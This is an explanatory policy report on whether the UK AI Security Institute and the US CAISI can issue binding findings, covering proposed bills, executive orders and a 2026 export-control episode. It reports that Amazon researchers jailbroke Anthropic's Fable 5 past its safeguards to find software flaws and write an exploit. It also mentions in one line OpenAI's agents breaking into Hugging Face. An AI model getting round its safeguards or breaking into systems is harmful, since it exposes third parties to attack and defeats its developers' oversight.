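# Can the UK AI Security Institute or the US CAISI issue binding findings about AI capabilities?

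## What the two institutes are and what makes a finding binding

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable AI models for their governments and tell officials what those models can do. Neither can order a developer to do anything on its own authority. No Act of Parliament or Congress lets either institute halt a training run, delay a release or demand access to a model, and companies that submit models for testing do so by agreement. An institute's conclusion could therefore bind a company only through another official's powers or a law that ties consequences to the institute's findings.

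### Where the institutes came from and where they sit

AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a British government team. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, after the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, describes it as the world's first government-backed body of its kind and classifies it as an advisory body.

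AISI's present name dates from 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced it at the Munich Security Conference. (The OECD entry wrongly gives January.) *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release of that day, promised a sharper focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and none on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing that the institute's job was to build up "a scientific basis of evidence" for policymakers. He added that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and that he had set up a new team inside it to study criminal misuse. Kyle could rename AISI in a speech and redirect it by instruction because it was part of his own department.

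In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), the notice of a committee hearing on the decision, lists three departments that share its work. AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, though the evidence for the move is slightly inconsistent. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, says that responsibility for the institute "will move", and in October the institute's website still described it as a directorate of DSIT. But the website appears to be out of date, because the Cabinet Office had announced a senior appointment at the institute in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The same reshuffle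 moved the Investment Security Unit, whose staff work on the government's powers over company takeovers that threaten national security, from the Cabinet Office to the business department, so AISI's new department no longer holds those powers.

CAISI has a similar history. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it in NIST. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuity. In it, the group's president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers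 still had to make sure the center had enough "resources and authority".

The US center got a third name in the autumn of 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the new name, which now appears on the center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The same page also carries news of a "CAISI Assessment", and CAISI remains the most convenient name for the center across all its name changes.

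The center is still in NIST. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) presented it and the Information Technology Laboratory as the two parts of the agency that work on AI. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the center's director resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center still had no permanent director in November, and its officials were by then also reporting informally to the White House. ABC News put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

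CAISI exists only by executive decision, and as of June 2026 Congress had not written it into law. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Putting CAISI in statute would make it harder to abolish but would not by itself give it power over anyone, since Congress can establish an office whose only job is to advise.

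The tasks listed on CAISI's page include no power to inspect, fine or forbid. The center makes "voluntary agreements" with developers, helps industry write "voluntary standards", runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and compares American systems with those of rival countries. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. Its written output is mostly guidance. For example, NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the center's draft practices for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. ABC News contrasted CAISI, which tests systems but does not prescribe standards, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs crash tests and also prescribes national car safety standards.

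### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that is meant to trigger extra safeguards or government action. To work, it needs a measurable ability, a level of that ability, and a consequence. Developers write such thresholds into their own safety policies, where the consequence might be tighter security around the model or a delayed release.

The US government also has a threshold, though calling it that settles little about its legal effect. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, directs several departments to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides where the threshold falls, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives CAISI no named role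 and includes its parent, NIST, only as the channel through which the other departments consult the Commerce Secretary.

A named official decides, using an official measurement, whether a model reaches the official level, but the order places no new obligations on the developer of a model that does. Under what the order calls a "voluntary framework", the developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. A separate clause rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

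An AI research automation threshold concerns how much of AI researchers' work AI can do without them. That work includes deciding what to try, writing the code, running the experiments and using the results to decide what to try next. AI models already do parts of it. A threshold has to mark some point between helping with parts of the job and doing all of it without a researcher.

Governments might care about this ability even though it harms nobody directly. A company whose models did all its research would no longer depend on how many researchers it could hire. Each generation of models might build the next while people understood less and less of the process. Other dangerous abilities, in cyber operations or biology, could then arrive sooner than anyone had planned for. People dispute how much sooner, because experiments would still need chips and time.

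Executive Order 14409 ties government access to a model's release date. That makes some sense for the cyber threshold, because a model that can break into computers is mostly a danger once outsiders can use it or steal it. But a model that does AI research can do that research inside the company that built it without being released, so the 30-day window might never open.

Neither institute's remit clearly names research automation, but neither excludes it. CAISI's page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the center should concentrate on. The center's tasks on that page also include assessing the capabilities of American and rival systems in general, which is broad enough to cover research automation. Kyle's letter on AISI likewise begins with weapons and crime and ends with the possibility of risks "from the models themselves". Either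 institute could test for research automation now, without new powers, if a developer gave it access.

### Five degrees of legal effect

A finding is a conclusion that an institute reaches about a model, whether the institute publishes it or gives it privately to officials. A determination is a statutory decision that changes someone's legal rights or duties. Official documents do not always follow this distinction. For example, Executive Order 14409 calls the NSA Director's decision a "determination", although the decision does not change developers' duties. UK and US courts have their own tests for whether an official statement has legal effect, and they give more weight to the statement's consequences than to its label.

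A finding is binding if it creates a legal duty that a court or regulator can enforce. A good deal lies between a report that nobody has to read and an order that a company has to obey, and it helps to separate five degrees:

1. No legal effect. AISI found that the latest open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and nobody's rights or duties changed.
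2. Evidence in court. A person harmed by a model sues its developer and puts an institute's report before the judge to show that the developer knew of the danger.
3. Something an official must consider or answer. A coroner in England and Wales who sees a risk of further deaths reports it to whoever could prevent them, and the recipient has 56 days to reply in writing but need not change anything.
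4. A trigger to which another law attaches duties. A British garage that fails a car in its annual roadworthiness test gives the owner no order, but the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive an older car without a current test certificate.
5. A direct order by the finder. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can decide that a weakness in government computers is too dangerous to leave and tell civilian federal agencies to fix it, in what is called a Binding Operational Directive.

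A finding can be legally binding without binding the AI developer. If the law requires an official to respond to a finding, a court can enforce that duty, but only against the official, who can meet it by reading the finding and disagreeing in writing. If the finding is a trigger, the law places a duty on the developer as soon as the finding is made, whatever the official thinks of it. Cybersecurity directives are likewise fully binding, but only on federal agencies, so a private AI company could ignore one without legal consequence.

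A trigger is also easy to confuse with plain influence. Suppose a finding alarms a minister, who responds by using a power that Parliament granted years ago for some other purpose. The minister's decision binds the company, but the minister was free to ignore the finding. On the scale above, the finding may therefore have no legal effect, even though the company would never have received the order without it. Much of the disagreement over whether the institutes' findings "already bind" is about whether this kind of influence should count.

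Unlike AISI and CAISI, the garage and the coroner also work under laws that already specify what follows from their conclusions. This difference in legal force doesn't come from the quality of the testing, since the garage's mechanics may be no better at judging cars than the institutes' scientists are at judging models.

### A worked case

Suppose an American company lets one of the institutes test its unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. The institute concludes that the model can do all the work of the company's AI researchers, and sends that finding to the company and to the institute's own government. The company keeps using the model.

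A finding with no legal effect would not require anyone to act. A finding that counted only as evidence could not be used until someone sued, and a model that nobody outside the company has used may not yet have harmed anyone who could sue. If the finding created a duty to answer, a minister or cabinet secretary would have to state on the record, by a fixed date, whether they had decided to act. If it were a trigger, a law already in place would set out what had to happen next. That law might require the developer to guard the model against theft and to stop using it for research until a regulator agrees. If the institute could issue direct orders, it would set those requirements itself.

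Three facts make this case hard. First, the model is unreleased, so rules that apply when a company sells or supplies a product may not cover it. Second, the finding concerns *all* of the researchers' work, which avoids an argument about percentages but leaves open how a tester could be sure. Third, the company is American, which affects the two institutes differently. CAISI would be reporting to the government with jurisdiction over the company, its staff and probably its computers. AISI would be reporting to a government that may have jurisdiction over none of these. AISI can get the Prime Minister's attention. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. But to act on the finding, a British minister would need a power that covered a foreign company's unreleased model, or some leverage over the company's business in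 Britain.

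## The view that findings should remain advice

People who want the institutes to stay advisory mostly agree that someone should act on alarming findings, but they want a minister, regulator or court to decide what to do, without the testers taking part in the decision. Both governments have so far taken this side. British ministers have not promised AISI any powers, and none of the three main proposals to codify CAISI would let it issue orders to AI developers about their models.

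### Candour, uncertainty and accountability

Developers can choose whether to let an institute test an unreleased model. If a bad result led straight to a ban, a company's lawyers would tell it to show as little as possible. Obernolte's bill to codify CAISI is evidently meant to avoid this. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that the committee took up in June, would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating an activity on the basis of information that a company gave the center about it. The information would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent.

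One precedent comes from aviation, where since 1976 American pilots have reported their own mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA gives pilots a reason to report by waiving some penalties for those who do, and it has kept all its powers over airlines. The scheme is good evidence for separating the people who collect information from the people who enforce rules, but we can learn little from it about an industry where nobody enforces rules.

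The second argument is that advice lets testers report their uncertainty honestly. Tests of AI models seldom give a clear yes or no. In an advisory report, testers can explain that a model wrote and ran most of the experiments it was given, chose badly among new ideas, and might do better with more computing power. If a statute attached duties to the finding, someone would have to reduce these results to a yes or no, and the company and the government would both have reasons to pressure whoever decided.

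That freedom weakens as the scientists' advice becomes more influential, because the pressure on them comes from what people expect to follow from a finding. If everyone knows that a minister will act on AISI's next report, the company has much the same reason to lobby AISI as it would if the report were legally binding.

Binding findings could also let testers decide whether to stop a company's research, though they have no special knowledge of the trade-offs and voters cannot remove them. Stopping the research might cost a country money and give a rival an advantage, and people disagree about how much risk is worth accepting to avoid that. MeriTalk reported that at a House hearing in early 2026, Obernolte described CAISI's evaluations as essential to "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". Under this approach, agencies that already regulate banks or medical devices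 would use CAISI's methods and apply their own powers, which works wherever a regulator has powers that fit the danger.

### The British government's reasons

The British government gave a similar answer in July 2025, when an MP asked whether it planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the technology department that Britain's existing regulators were "best placed" to oversee most AI systems, and should do so where people use them. She said government departments were giving those regulators direction and helping them learn about AI. Clark did not mention the institute or rule out giving it powers later, but on her reasoning it hardly needs them. If the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator deals with AI in banks, AISI only has to tell them what the models can do.

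This suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice much better than a model that does AI research. A model working inside the company that built it is in use, but no British regulator supervises AI research as a sector. If the company is American, the use may be outside Britain. Clark's "most" leaves room for exceptions, though she did not name any.

The policy was still drawing the same complaint a year later. On 4 June 2026, the Lords debated whether Britain needs a general AI law. According to Westminster Brief, the peer who opened the debate criticised the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary and so-called domain-specific approach".

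Other peers have tried to give AISI's conclusions legal weight through a bill on cyber security. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of amendments tabled by 26 August, includes one from Baroness Kidron about small digital service providers, which the bill's security duties would otherwise leave out. A small provider would come under those duties if AISI or the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, "determines" that its service poses a risk out of proportion to its size. Lord Tarassenko proposed requiring digital service providers that rely on AI to follow AISI's guidance on security risks. Kidron's amendment would make AISI's conclusion a full trigger for legal duties. It would also give small companies a good reason to keep AISI at a distance, and AISI would lose the cooperation that defenders of advice value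 most.

### NIST's voluntary tradition

The American case for advice rests partly on CAISI's place within NIST. NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its main work has always been measurement. Its handbook of requirements for scales and fuel pumps has legal force only where a state has adopted it. Its 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing the risk of computer attacks, is voluntary for companies, but President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017. In both cases, NIST supplied the technical content, and the states or the president made it compulsory.

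Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants CAISI to continue that work. He told the hearing covered by MeriTalk that the priority was "to focus on what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. He argued that good standards would help AI spread through many industries. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, made a similar case in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), published by Senator Todd Young's office. She praised a bill that "brings together private sector and government experts to develop voluntary standards".

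However, NIST's long success with voluntary standards is a better reason to let CAISI write them than to leave its findings without legal effect. A standard tells everyone how to measure something. It can wait until the industry agrees on it, and a company that adopts it late is a nuisance. A finding is about one company's model at one moment and may be urgent, so a company that ignores a correct warning could be dangerous.

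### Three proposals to codify CAISI

Obernolte wants to put CAISI in statute mainly for continuity. He told the same hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". The three proposals differ on the separate question of whether anyone would have to obey a permanent center, or even answer it.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has gone furthest. It would establish the center in NIST under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would:

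- evaluate and improve AI systems' defences against tampering, theft and manipulation;
- test American systems and those of foreign adversaries;
- support voluntary standards and check whether companies adopt them;
- compare the progress of AI at home and in adversary countries.

Companies could sign voluntary agreements to have their systems tested for risks to national or economic security, with classified tests where appropriate. A separate clause denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

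The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which Representative George Whitesides offered and the committee adopted by voice vote, also adds "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development" to the risks that the bill's voluntary agreements cover. The center would test for it "as considered practicable and appropriate". That would be a clearer mandate than CAISI has now, but a company could still decline the test or ignore the result.

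H.R. 9363 even calls for something like a capability threshold. Within 180 days, the center would have to work with intelligence and cybersecurity officials to publish a definition of a "covered artificial intelligence system", based on the characteristics and capabilities that matter to national or economic security. The definition would determine which systems much of the center's work covers. It would impose no new duties on developers whose models met it, although a later Congress could add duties using the same definition.

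The White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council, but no official would have to reply. The Commerce Secretary would report to Congress each year on new capabilities that might affect national security. That report would follow the President's budget, so Congress might not read about a July finding until the following spring.

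The bill could make a finding weaker in one respect than it is now. It bans regulatory use of information that a company "shared with or provided to" the director, and it is unclear whether that includes the result of a test on the company's model. If it does, a regulator with authority over the developer could learn from the center that a model was dangerous and be forbidden to regulate on that basis. If the ban covers only the company's own documents and data, regulators could act on the center's conclusions, but companies would get much less protection. The developer in the worked case would certainly argue that the ban covers test results. Congress could settle the point in a sentence, but it would have to choose between encouraging companies to be candid with the center and letting regulators act on what the center finds.

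The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none, according to its record of the session. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI received in 2026, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The center would also lapse five years after the bill became law, which limits the continuity that Obernolte wants. He called the sum "insufficient", Roll Call reported, and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an attempt to lift the bill's cap of 15 on technical experts hired at special rates of pay. Kratsios told him in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By then the bill had not gone beyond the committee.

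The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3952, is a milder proposal. It would have the center help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. Some of the 17 functions it lists are close to what CAISI does now, such as working out how to test AI systems and supporting red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Others have little to do with dangerous capabilities, such as guidance on labelling AI-generated content and a list of occupations that people should train for. The center could assess AI systems, but only with public information or information that companies had volunteered. None of the 17 functions attaches a consequence to the center's conclusions, and none mentions AI that does AI research.

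Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced S. 3952 on 26 February 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The sponsors' announcement gives no budget for the center. Part of the bill could also become law within a larger House proposal, which has since borrowed its text on CAISI, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out.

That larger proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would give the center 27 duties. Most are advisory, but one is to license the private auditors that large AI developers would have to hire. The center could suspend or revoke an auditor's licence, a decision that would legally bind the auditor but not the developer. It would also read the auditors' reports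 and could refer cases to the Attorney General for enforcement.

A referral from the center could thus lead to a court case against a developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts fines for breaking the draft's transparency rules at up to $1 million a day. But the offence would be failing to write, publish or follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, or breaking the auditing rules. The center could not start a case merely by finding that a model was too capable.

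The plans would have to cover a company's internal use of its models, which is important for research automation. However, each developer would set its own risk thresholds, and the draft counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also come from particular causes, such as help with a weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. A finding that a model could do all of a company's AI research would not meet that definition unless someone also showed how that ability could lead to one of those harms.

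The Trahan–Obernolte draft repeats H.R. 9363's ban on using companies' information for regulation. The same section lets the center refer cases for enforcement, and nothing in it reconciles the two provisions. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, let the center charge fees to auditors and large developers, and end the center's statutory existence after three years.

A commission of House Democrats said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect it to get through committee or the House. On 23 July its sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza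 Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as drawn from the draft. It keeps the independent audits and incident reporting. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

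### When a company stops cooperating

Voluntary testing is weak because a company can stop taking part, and it is most likely to do so when it expects a bad result, which is when a finding would be most useful. Obernolte and Trahan seem to recognise this problem themselves. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called the White House's voluntary review of new models "an important step", and added that many people were asking "whether our laws can keep up".

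Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that companies have their own reasons to take part. Governments hold secret knowledge about nuclear weapons and foreign hackers that a company cannot lawfully obtain, so a developer that wants to know whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon needs the government's testers. Refusing also achieves little once a model is on sale, because the institutes can then use it like any other customer.

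Neither reply helps much with research automation. Judging whether a model can do AI research doesn't require state secrets, and the company's own researchers are best placed to judge. The model may also never go on sale. If the developer in the worked case had refused the test, the institute would probably have had nothing to report.

A better reply is that compulsion might give testers access to a model but little help from the company. Testers need to know how the model was trained and which tools bring out its best performance, and a company under orders can limit itself to supplying what the order describes. An institute could then test the model with a poor setup and wrongly conclude that it was well below the threshold.

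That is a real drawback, but Congress has accepted it before for NIST. After the World Trade Center collapsed, it passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST enter the site of a building failure, inspect records and subpoena witnesses. NIST's conclusions are still only recommendations. It cannot impose a building code, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Congress could do the same for AI by letting CAISI demand access to a model while leaving its findings as advice. The danger that companies will walk away is therefore a strong argument for compulsory access but a poor one for binding findings. A more serious objection to leaving findings as advice is that CAISI could get full access, reach the right conclusion and report it to officials who have no power to act.

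## The view that findings already bind in practice through other officials' powers

An institute does not need power of its own if an official who has power acts on its findings. Suppose the Commerce Secretary can take a model off the market, and CAISI tells the Secretary that the model is dangerous. The developer has strong reason to treat CAISI's conclusion as an order, whatever its legal status. Developers who expect this will fix the problems CAISI raises before any official contacts them.

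A finding can bind in this way only if an official has a power suited to the danger and uses it because of the finding. Events in the United States in 2026 showed that officials can take an AI model off the market within hours, but they are much weaker evidence that any official did so because of CAISI.

### The June executive order

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces Executive Order 14409 to April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Officials then argued for weeks over how compulsory government testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, made testing voluntary. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60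 days to design the testing, and nothing required them to use CAISI's tests. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

The order rests on the President's general authority and names no statute that would let him license AI models. An article in the legal journal Just Security argued that he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without such a statute. The order's clause against licensing covers only the section on frontier models, and a separate clause preserves whatever authority the law already gives a department. An official who already had a suitable power could therefore have used it the next day without breaching the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted ten days after the order.

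### Mythos and Fable go offline

Anthropic released a new model in two versions on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work, and Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards against misuse, went on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then used a "jailbreak" to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about this. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) recounts that the government acted within about a day.

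Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reasons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged on, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

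The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

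Nobody has shown that Lutnick relied on CAISI, even though it exists to settle technical disputes like this one, and the best reporting suggests that he did not. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the center as "only peripherally involved". Officials briefed Chris Fall, its director at the time, on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. In Transformer's account, the outcome depended on a struggle between Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, and Lutnick may have mattered less than they did. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the bill to codify CAISI, asked Lutnick which parts of government or outside evaluators had prepared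 the technical case.

CAISI may have disagreed with the decision. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards as they were before and after the company's fix, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting this, and it does not say when CAISI formed that opinion. Officials had reportedly told CAISI that month to stop publishing evaluations, so it could hardly correct Anthropic's account. If CAISI's testers already thought well of the safeguards on 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted the model despite its own experts' opinion of them.

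Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had first evaluated "diversion risks", which in export control are the risks of a product ending up with someone who should not have it. On 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests.

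The best evidence for the view that findings already bind is the lifting of the restriction on Fable. Lutnick's decision of 30 June was a binding determination because it changed what Anthropic could legally do. By that day CAISI had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought highly of both. The tests may have helped persuade Lutnick, though nobody has shown that they did. Even if they did, the decision was still his to make, and CAISI's influence would have favoured the developer.

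Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider the licence requirement if the company failed to honour its commitments, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. Anthropic's cooperation with testers is still voluntary on paper, but the company now risks facing the licence requirement again if it stops.

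### How Commerce can restrict a model by letter

Lutnick's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs exports of civilian products that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau can restrict physical goods, software and "technology", which the regulations define as the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item.

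The bureau usually works from a list that assigns classification numbers to types of product. A product's number and destination together determine whether an exporter needs a licence. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights, the values a model learns in training, to that list. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, so in June 2026 the list had no obvious entry for Fable or Mythos.

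The regulations also let the bureau restrict an unlisted product because of who might use it or for what. To do this quickly, it sends one company what exporters call an "is informed" letter. The steps are short:

1. The bureau concludes that a company's product could go to a forbidden use or user, such as the intelligence service of a hostile country's armed forces.
2. It tells the company in writing that certain exports now need a licence. It does not have to publish the letter, propose a rule or invite comments.
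3. The duty starts when the company is told. The company must apply for a licence and wait, or stop the exports. Deliberate violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.
4. The bureau can grant licences, narrow the requirement or withdraw it, again by letter.

Officials had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the tool was not new but the breadth of this order was unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

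Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* shows that the letter fits poorly with the regulations it cited. One covers military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also covered a schoolteacher in Canada. Lutnick also cited a clause of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether he had completed the interdepartmental consultation and public notice that the Act requires before officials identify such a technology.

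A more basic problem is whether using Fable counts as exporting it. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But Fable's users get answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which suggests that the House also saw a gap.

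The government has two plausible replies. First, a rival can train its own model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions, a process called distillation, so access may give away some of what the weights contain. Second, an answer might itself be controlled technology if it explains how to build or use a cyber weapon. The first argument conflicts with how the regulations treat ordinary software. Handing over a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The second argument would justify restricting particular outputs much more easily than banning all foreign use.

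Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A weak legal argument can be enough when an official's order takes effect immediately and the company it targets wants its product back on sale within days.

### Why courts have little say

Companies that object to a federal decision normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside an agency's action if the agency ignored important evidence, gave no sensible reasons or skipped a required procedure. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of that law, including the parts on public comment and judicial review. Congress has written similar exclusions into export control law since 1949. The usual defence is that these decisions depend on secret intelligence and foreign policy, which judges are badly placed to assess, and that an exporter could ship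 the goods before a court ruled.

The exclusion isn't complete. A company can still get a hearing before the department fines it, and it can argue in court that an order violates the Constitution or that the department went plainly beyond the powers Congress gave it. The argument about powers is hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, because the company had not shown that the department was violating a clear command in the Act.

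Anthropic could have gone to court to argue that answering a question isn't an export. But the exclusion left it no ordinary way to argue that Lutnick had overrated the jailbreak or ignored tests by his own department's experts. A CAISI finding would help with these last two arguments because they are about evidence.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable, asked a court on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers. The case's main question remains open, and the same thing could easily happen again, because a restriction that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge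 can rule on it.

Freedom from review lets officials use the power quickly, but it also makes CAISI less important. An agency that expects to defend its decision in court needs a record of careful technical work, and its officials would hesitate to contradict their own testers. Without that review, Lutnick could act on a report from Amazon and leave the reasons out of his letter.

### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

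Less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

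Neither White House office can license a product, and nobody cited a statute, but OpenAI agreed anyway. It began a limited preview on 26 June and said this was not its preferred way to release models.

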